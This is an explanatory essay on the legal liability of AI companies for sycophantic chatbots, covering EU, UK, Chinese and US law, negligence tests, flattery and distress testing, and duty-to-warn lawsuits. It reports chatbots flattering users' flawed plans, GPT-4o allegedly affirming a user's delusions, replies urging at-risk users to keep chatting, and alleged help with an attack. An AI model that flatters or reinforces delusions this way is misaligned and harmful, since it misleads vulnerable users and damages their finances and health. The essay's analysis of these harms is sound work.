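The EU's AI Act doesn't mention flattery, but one of its bans could cover it. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if four conditions hold:

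1. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
2. It does this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The woman could make a fair case on all four. The praise hid a gap in her budget and led her to resign, and she lost her savings. Under the Act's preamble, significant harm includes effects on people's financial interests, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

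Her difficulty is that the technique must be "purposefully" manipulative. The company would say that it never meant to manipulate anyone and that the flattery was an accident of training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines weaken that defence, since they recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, including through training on human feedback. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a court could give "purposefully" its ordinary meaning. A company whose chatbot flattered users by accident would then escape the ban, while one that knew about the flattery and kept it because customers came back would be at greater risk.

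A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It too applies to effects as well as objectives, and it doesn't contain the word "purposefully". In the manic version, her illness might count as a disability. The question would then be whether a chatbot that treats everyone the same can "exploit" it. A chatbot that uses a stored diagnosis to seem closer to her would fit the word much better.

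National authorities enforce these bans with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When setting a fine, they consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Act gives the woman a right to complain to an authority, but not a right to compensation.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes companies strictly liable to compensate people for harm caused by defective products. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. California's courts have not settled either point for chatbots.

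A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect, considering how they can foreseeably use it. Claimants have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows it is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. This could help a patient who can't inspect a chatbot's model but whose psychiatrist thinks the chatbot worsened her mania.

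The healthy woman would get nothing, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. The manic woman could claim for the worsening of her illness and perhaps for resulting financial losses, depending on national law.

Even she might fail, because information isn't a product, according to the directive's preamble. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the older directive to an Austrian newspaper that had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company would compare its replies to the newspaper column. Her lawyers would answer that the newspaper made one mistake, whereas the chatbot's design produces the same mistake for anyone with a bad plan.

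The directive applies to products released after 9 December 2026. A model released in November 2026 falls under the older rules, which don't clearly cover software, unless the company later modifies it substantially. Developers replace their models so often that most users will soon be talking to one released after the deadline. Each member state must also write the directive into its own law by 9 December. Until it does, people there normally can't use the directive to sue a private company, so a slow government could leave its citizens with the older rules for a while.

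### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's Online Safety Act places duties on search engines and on services where users share content with one another. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies that neglect these duties, even if they intended no harm. The Act applies to some generative AI services, but its narrow definitions have so far left out general-purpose assistants, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). Extending the Act to these assistants would require companies to reduce content that promotes suicide or encourages serious self-harm, but not to make their chatbots less flattering.

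China's internet regulator addressed emotional dependence directly in draft rules for human-like AI services, published for comment in December 2025. The draft barred companies from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A company that caused dependence by accident could argue that it never had such a goal. But the draft also required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene when either became extreme. Another clause banned using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce users to make unreasonable decisions. That clause is closer to the woman's complaint than anything in the American laws. However, a draft is not legally binding, and detecting dependence would require companies to monitor their users' feelings closely.

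### Gradual harm

| Law | Does it cover nightly praise of an adult's business plan? | Who can enforce it | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | No | Injured users | No |
| New York, 2025 law | No | Attorney general | No |
| California, Adam's Law | No, unless the company hasn't determined her age | Public prosecutors; injured children and their parents | It raises the maximum penalty |
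| New York, 2026 law | No, once the company has checked her age | Attorney general | No |
| EU AI Act | Perhaps, if the technique counts as purposefully manipulative | National authorities | It may affect both liability and the fine |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Only if she suffers a covered harm, such as a recognised psychological injury | Injured people | No |

A protocol triggered by explicit talk of suicide will also miss many people who are in danger. Peart and colleagues at the University of Oxford criticise California's SB 243 and New York's 2025 law for leaving out distress that emerges indirectly and gradually. They cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, professionals had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

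Peart and colleagues also tested how well chatbots notice gradual distress. They worked with three community mental health workers to write nine scenarios in which a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. No single sign was a crisis, but together they were worrying. The researchers put all five signs into one message or spread them over 21, and checked whether the chatbot's final reply met the standard the mental health workers had set.

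GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard in 26 to 59% of conversations when the signs appeared together, but in only 3 to 6% when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better, with 68 to 97% and 59 to 87%. The user's messages were scripted, and another group of professionals might have set a different standard. But both versions contained the same signs, so the drop shows that the models had trouble connecting them. The two laws require a referral only after an explicit statement, which these conversations did not have to include.

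The researchers tested whether models notice distress, but the healthy woman has none. A rule against flattery could protect her without anyone having to detect an illness or guess her feelings. California and New York have written such rules, but they let companies stop applying them once they establish that the user is an adult.

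## What reasonable care would involve

A company can obey all of these statutes and still be negligent, because courts generally treat a safety statute as a minimum and a jury may decide that a reasonable company would have done more. For adults who come to a chatbot for approval, the statutes require so little that nearly any useful measure would go beyond them.

### Testing for flattery before release

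A simple test is to give the chatbot the same business plan twice, once with a realistic budget and once with the rent figure halved. A chatbot fails if it calls both versions brilliant or finds fault with everything. Testers should use the same interface as customers, with memory switched on, because both can change how much a model flatters.

Testing a model on a few hundred flawed plans is enough to detect frequent overpraise. If it overpraises 80 of 400 plans, its true rate is probably between 16% and 24%, and a small team could read that many replies in a few days. The large gap that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found between the best and worst models is good evidence that such tests can distinguish candid models from flattering ones, but it isn't evidence that fewer users came to harm.

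A failed test should also be enough to stop a launch. In April 2025 OpenAI's testers had doubts about an update, but the company released it anyway because the trial users liked it. A careful company would set the pass mark before seeing any results and leave the decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on user numbers. It would also write new test plans for each release, since developers could otherwise train a model to pass the old ones.

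### Whether the test is worth a delay

The main cost of testing is time. American lawyers often weigh such costs with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and sank. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

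B < P × L

Suppose that testing an update for sycophancy delays it by two weeks, at a cost of $3 million. There is a 10% chance that the update flatters badly, in which case 1,000 users will make decisions they would otherwise have avoided and lose $50,000 each, or $50 million in total. The tests would catch four in five such updates, so the loss they can be expected to prevent is

0.10 × 0.80 × $50 million = $4 million

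The tests would prevent losses greater than the cost of the delay, so skipping them would be careless. But all these numbers are invented. If the chance of a bad update were 5%, the tests would prevent only $2 million of losses and, under the formula, the company could skip them without being careless. Nobody knows the real probability before testing, and a company that has never tested can choose whichever figure suits it.

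The $50 million also leaves out illness and death. Regulators do put a price on these. The US Department of Transportation, for example, values a prevented death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety rules. Many people find it repugnant to weigh a life against a launch date. Defenders of the practice reply that a company that releases an update today has made that trade-off, whether or not it put a dollar value on the harm.

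Another objection is that the formula counts every dollar equally, no matter who loses it. The company saves the $3 million, while the users bear the losses. Damages would correct this if the users could sue, but the healthy woman probably can't recover her savings. A company that counted only its own legal bills would therefore test too little.

Law professor Eugene Volokh raises a constitutional objection in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*. He argues that weighing the cost of precautions against losses is too vague a basis for liability for speech, since speakers can't tell in advance which precautions a jury will think efficient. That is a reason for courts to be cautious, but a company can still use the formula to plan its own releases, where its more common mistake will be to leave out users' losses.

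### Testing long conversations

The woman asks for approval every night, so the company also needs to know how its chatbot behaves on the thirtieth night. The November 2026 study by Peart and colleagues found that most models miss signs of distress when a user mentions them gradually. The study did not test for flattery, but a company could use the same design to test for it.

Each of the nine scenarios contained five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, at one of three levels of seriousness. The signs either all appeared in the last of 21 messages or were spread over messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. A control version had none. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations on six models in June and July 2026.

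A language model then graded the final reply on a five-step scale: no acknowledgement, empathy only, a gentle suggestion to seek support, a firm instruction to seek it, and putting the user's safety before the task. Two mental health support workers had separately chosen the step they expected in each scenario. When the two workers disagreed, the researchers used the lower step.

| Model | Met the workers' standard: signs together | Met the standard: signs spread out | At least suggested support: signs together | At least suggested support: signs spread out |
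|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |

GPT-5.5 offered some support in 71% of the conversations where the signs were spread out but met the workers' standard in only 3%, because the workers expected more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. Readers who think the workers asked for too much can look at the last two columns, where four models still did much worse when the signs were spread out. The workers' expectations hardly changed between the two versions.

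Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded the replies, is made by the same company as the two best performers. One of the researchers graded 80 replies by hand and agreed closely with it. A bias towards Claude would also distort the ranking of the models more than the drop within each one. The researchers tested the models through the programming interface, with no system prompt and reasoning switched off, so customers may get better or worse replies.

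Peart and colleagues suggest that the developers' own rules may explain part of the difference. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models never to override what the user has asked for, while Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information that a user would want. The data can't show whether these rules caused the difference. But the distinction matters to the woman, because if she asks for help with a logo on the night she mentions her rent, a model that sticks to the question will design the logo without bringing up her rent.

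A company could test for flattery by putting a plan's flaws into one message or spreading them over a month of cheerful chat, then checking whether the chatbot still raises them. Three university researchers ran a study of this size, so a large developer can't claim that such a test is too expensive.

### Monitoring after release

Tests before release will miss rare failures. If a model makes no serious mistake in 3,000 test conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. On a service as large as ChatGPT, that rate would affect hundreds of thousands of people.

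A careful company would therefore give an update to a small group first, have a model grade a random sample of their conversations for unearned praise, and compare the rate with the old version's. In its April 2025 trial, OpenAI measured whether users liked the update, a test that a flattering model will pass. Anthropic's researchers have classified 1.5 million conversations from one week, so the method works at scale. It requires some computing and some loss of privacy, though the company needs only the overall rate, not users' names.

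Monitoring protects users only if the company acts on what it finds. In a lawsuit filed in March 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged his son to take his own life. According to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), the father also alleges that Google's systems had flagged the account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. If that is right, Google could already detect the risk but needed a rule for responding to repeated flags.

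### Support without endorsement

A supportive reply can take someone's hopes seriously while judging the plan separately. A chatbot might tell the healthy woman that her menu is well thought out, that her rent figure is about half what nearby shops pay, and that she should get two quotes before she resigns. In the manic version, it would also mention what she has said about her episode and urge her to wait a week and call her doctor. When a user believes he is being followed, clinicians usually advise neither agreeing nor arguing with him. The reply can acknowledge that he is frightened, ask how he has been sleeping, and suggest he talk to someone he trusts.

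Companies don't have to make their chatbots cold to reduce harmful flattery, since Cheng and colleagues found that warmth alone did not distort people's judgement. Training can also help. Clinicians judged OpenAI's updated model of October 2025 better than GPT-4o at responding to signs of psychosis and mania.

The drawback is that a model may overcorrect and discourage good plans. Experts also disagree about what a good reply is. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some put safety first and others cared more about keeping the person engaged or respecting their culture. A company can't train its model towards a single correct answer about a delusion, as it can about a rent figure.

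### Breaks and referrals

A break lets excitement fade and gives the user a chance to sleep or talk to someone else. There is little evidence that reminders achieve this, and users can easily dismiss a notice that appears every hour. Suggesting a break when the pattern is worrying, such as a fifth night of chatting at 3 a.m., would make more sense. The company should also stop its chatbot from undermining this advice. In one study that Peart and colleagues cite, 14% of replies to simulated users at risk of suicide encouraged them to keep chatting.

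Referral has a clearer purpose, but it depends on someone being available to help. The British Medical Association estimated that 1.7 million people in England were waiting for mental health care in 2025, and in a survey of people who used community services, 42% said they had got worse while they waited. In the United States, 157 million people live in areas short of mental health professionals. A chatbot that gives a phone number and ends the discussion may leave someone without help for months. A better reply would also suggest something the user can do tonight, such as giving the car keys to a sister, and continue the conversation.

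### Detecting illness and reviewing flags

Some measures require the company to work out which users are ill. Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users and 0.07% of them, or 630,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. The percentage is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both detector rates are assumptions.

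| Group | Calculation | People flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Users with signs of psychosis or mania | 630,000 × 0.90 | 567,000 |
| Everyone else | 899,370,000 × 0.01 | about 8,994,000 |

Only about 6% of the flags are correct. The detector is fairly accurate, but healthy users outnumber ill ones so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of correct flags to only about 39%.

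With 16 wrong flags for every right one, a response does more good than harm only if it helps an ill user more than 16 times as much as it hurts a healthy one. A candid reply and a question about sleep easily meet this standard. Calling the police does not, because a visit from armed officers can terrify a healthy person and may not help an ill one at all. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning that automated detection of suicide risk on social media can lead to confrontations with police and unnecessary hospital stays. It recommends sending cases of self-harm to crisis services instead.

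Human reviewers can rule out some false alarms, but not on this scale. At five minutes each, 9.6 million flags would take about 800,000 hours. If that many flags arrived every week, the company would need about 20,000 full-time reviewers, and about nine million healthy people would have a stranger reading their chats. It would be better to let software handle the mild responses and reserve reviewers for the few cases where the company might contact a relative, an ambulance or the police. Reviewers also make mistakes, so a second person should check any decision to clear an account in those cases.

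### Reporting incidents

Drug companies in the United States must report serious, unexpected side effects to the regulator within 15 days, even without proof that the drug caused them. The regulator then looks for patterns that no single doctor could see. A similar system for chatbots would collect reports from users, relatives and clinicians and share them between companies, so that one developer could learn from another's bad update before making the same change.

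A system for reporting harm from chatbots is clearly needed, because hospital researchers in Denmark and Tennessee could find only the cases that staff had happened to record. Reports of drug side effects have led regulators to withdraw medicines, which is encouraging, though delusions will be harder to trace to a product than liver damage. Publicity also increases the number of such reports, and companies will worry that plaintiffs could use them in court. The US aviation reporting system keeps pilots' names confidential and shields them from some penalties, partly because people who fear punishment don't report their errors.

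### Product maker, professional or fiduciary

How much of this a company owes its users depends on what kind of relationship it has with them.

| Standard | What it requires | For the healthy woman | For the manic woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product maker | Reasonable care in design, testing and warnings | Test for unearned praise and reduce it | Allow for the fact that some users will be ill |
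| Professional | The skill of a competent member of the profession | Check her budget, as an accountant would | Ask about sleep and treatment, and follow up, as a therapist would |
| Fiduciary | Loyalty to the user's interests ahead of the company's own | Never keep the flattery because it brings her back | Never use her diagnosis to deepen her attachment |

The ordinary standard already covers testing, monitoring and candid replies, and it suits a product that people use for everything from recipes to grief.

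The professional standard normally applies to people who claim professional skill. British regulators similarly treat software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. Applying the standard to every chatbot would probably lead companies to make their chatbots refuse emotional conversations, because the products couldn't meet it. In one study that Peart and colleagues cite, models responded inappropriately to at least 20% of descriptions of psychiatric symptoms on average, compared with 7% for human therapists. A company that advertises its chatbot as a therapist has weaker grounds to object to the standard.

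A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must put the client's interests first. Jack Balkin has argued since the 2010s that online companies should be "information fiduciaries", because they know a lot about their users, who have to trust them without being able to check what they do. He thinks these companies should owe users duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, though less demanding ones than a doctor owes. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. Lior notes that lawmakers and courts have not widely adopted the idea.

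Loyalty addresses the incentive behind flattery more directly than the other two standards do. A company that takes reasonable care in testing can still choose whichever passing version wins more return visits, but a loyal company couldn't if the extra visits came from telling people what they wanted to hear. But someone has to decide what a user's interests are, and the woman may sincerely put her business ahead of her salary. A narrow duty not to exploit what a company knows about a user to keep her chatting avoids most of this problem and leaves her free to take risks with her own money.

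### Duties to third parties

Sometimes a flattered user hurts someone else. The leading case on warning potential victims is the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians alerted the campus police, who questioned him and let him go, and he later killed her. The court held that when a therapist decides, or should decide, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. By Lior's count, 29 states now impose such a duty and another 17 permit therapists to give a warning.

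As Fortune (2026) summarizes the logic, someone who has special knowledge of a serious threat and can act on it may have to do so. Lior would extend a narrow version of this to AI companies. But even therapists, who know their patients and are trained to judge danger, predict violence badly, and a company mostly relies on a classifier. If 900 of its 900 million users were planning an attack, the detector described above would flag 810 of them along with nine million other people. Only about one flag in 11,000 would be right, so a duty to report every flag would be absurd. The case for a duty is much stronger once an employee has read the conversation and knows who is in danger.

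In April 2026, a woman suing anonymously as Jane Doe filed a stalking suit against OpenAI. According to her complaint, which The Volokh Conspiracy quotes at length, GPT-4o convinced her former boyfriend that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were after him. When his family and friends urged him to get help, it allegedly rated him "level 10 in sanity". She alleges that it also helped him write clinical-sounding reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients.

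The complaint also says that OpenAI's software flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and closed his account. An employee allegedly reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although the chats named people he was targeting. Doe reported him in November. OpenAI allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing. Police arrested him in January.

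OpenAI said it had suspended the accounts it could identify and had kept improving how ChatGPT handles distress, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). Four days after Doe sued, a judge ordered the company to keep the man's account blocked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Volokh doubts that most of her claims will succeed, because she alleges emotional distress rather than physical injury and because the harm came from speech. He thinks she might do better with a negligent defamation claim, which she hasn't made.

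Whatever its legal duty, a careful company would have acted on the victim's report. She had identified herself and named the user, so the company did not need mass surveillance or prediction to act.

A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the victims, sued OpenAI in May 2026, and a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Joshi's complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave the accused gunman information for the attack and that OpenAI "should have realized" where his messages were leading (LegalReader, 2026, *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT*). PBS reports that OpenAI denied any wrongdoing in "this terrible crime". In its motion to dismiss one of the suits, the company argued that it could not have known what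 the accused gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360.

OpenAI has a fair argument that it had no duty to warn, unless evidence emerges that an employee saw the messages. But the allegation that its product helped with the planning is a separate matter, since a company can owe care in what its chatbot tells people even if it has no duty to report them. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) says that when people use an AI system to attack others, their wrongdoing may relieve the developer of liability, but that a negligence claim leaves more room to argue that the developer should have taken precautions. Flattery plays little part in the allegation about planning, though it is central to Doe's case.

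OpenAI has addressed *Tarasoff* directly in the suits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, where an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in February 2026. The company had banned her account the previous June over conversations about gun violence. Its staff discussed telling the police but decided against it, and she opened a second account. In September, OpenAI argued that the suits belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In December, it told the court that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused over 1,800 of her prompts and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

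Those refusals support OpenAI's claim that the chatbot behaved well, but triggering 1,800 of them also made the user unusually easy to notice. Because people had reviewed her account, her case is closer to *Tarasoff* than the Florida case is. Doe's case is closer still, unless the evidence in this case shows that the reviewers knew whom the user might attack.

### Privacy and lost benefits

Reporting users can also harm people. In September 2026 police in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic reported her messages to Claude, in which she said she would attack a sheriff's office. She may have been dangerous or just venting to a chatbot. Cheon and colleagues would allow a company to report a user only for a serious risk to someone's life or safety, and normally only if the harm is imminent and the target identifiable. A person would have to review the case first, and the company would have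 to publish its criteria in advance. They examined the policies of six American companies and found that only OpenAI said people make the decision. None disclosed exactly which facts would trigger a report, or whether the user would find out afterwards.

Lior suggests that weak privacy online makes a duty to warn easier to justify, since companies have less confidentiality to break than therapists do. For many users, it makes the duty harder to justify. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who believed their interviewer was a computer were less afraid to open up. If users learn that a stranger may read their worst thoughts and phone the police, those who most need to talk will keep quiet, and the company will lose the warning signs it was looking for. Lior concedes that a broad duty could also tempt companies to stop monitoring, in the hope that they can't be blamed for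 what they never saw.

Chatbots that refuse to discuss feelings would have a downside too. In a survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. Of those users, 66% found it beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, while 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm. People can misjudge what helped or hurt them, and someone who liked being flattered may count the flattery as a benefit. Still, a company that shut down these conversations to protect the users who reported harm would also take them away from the larger number who found them beneficial.
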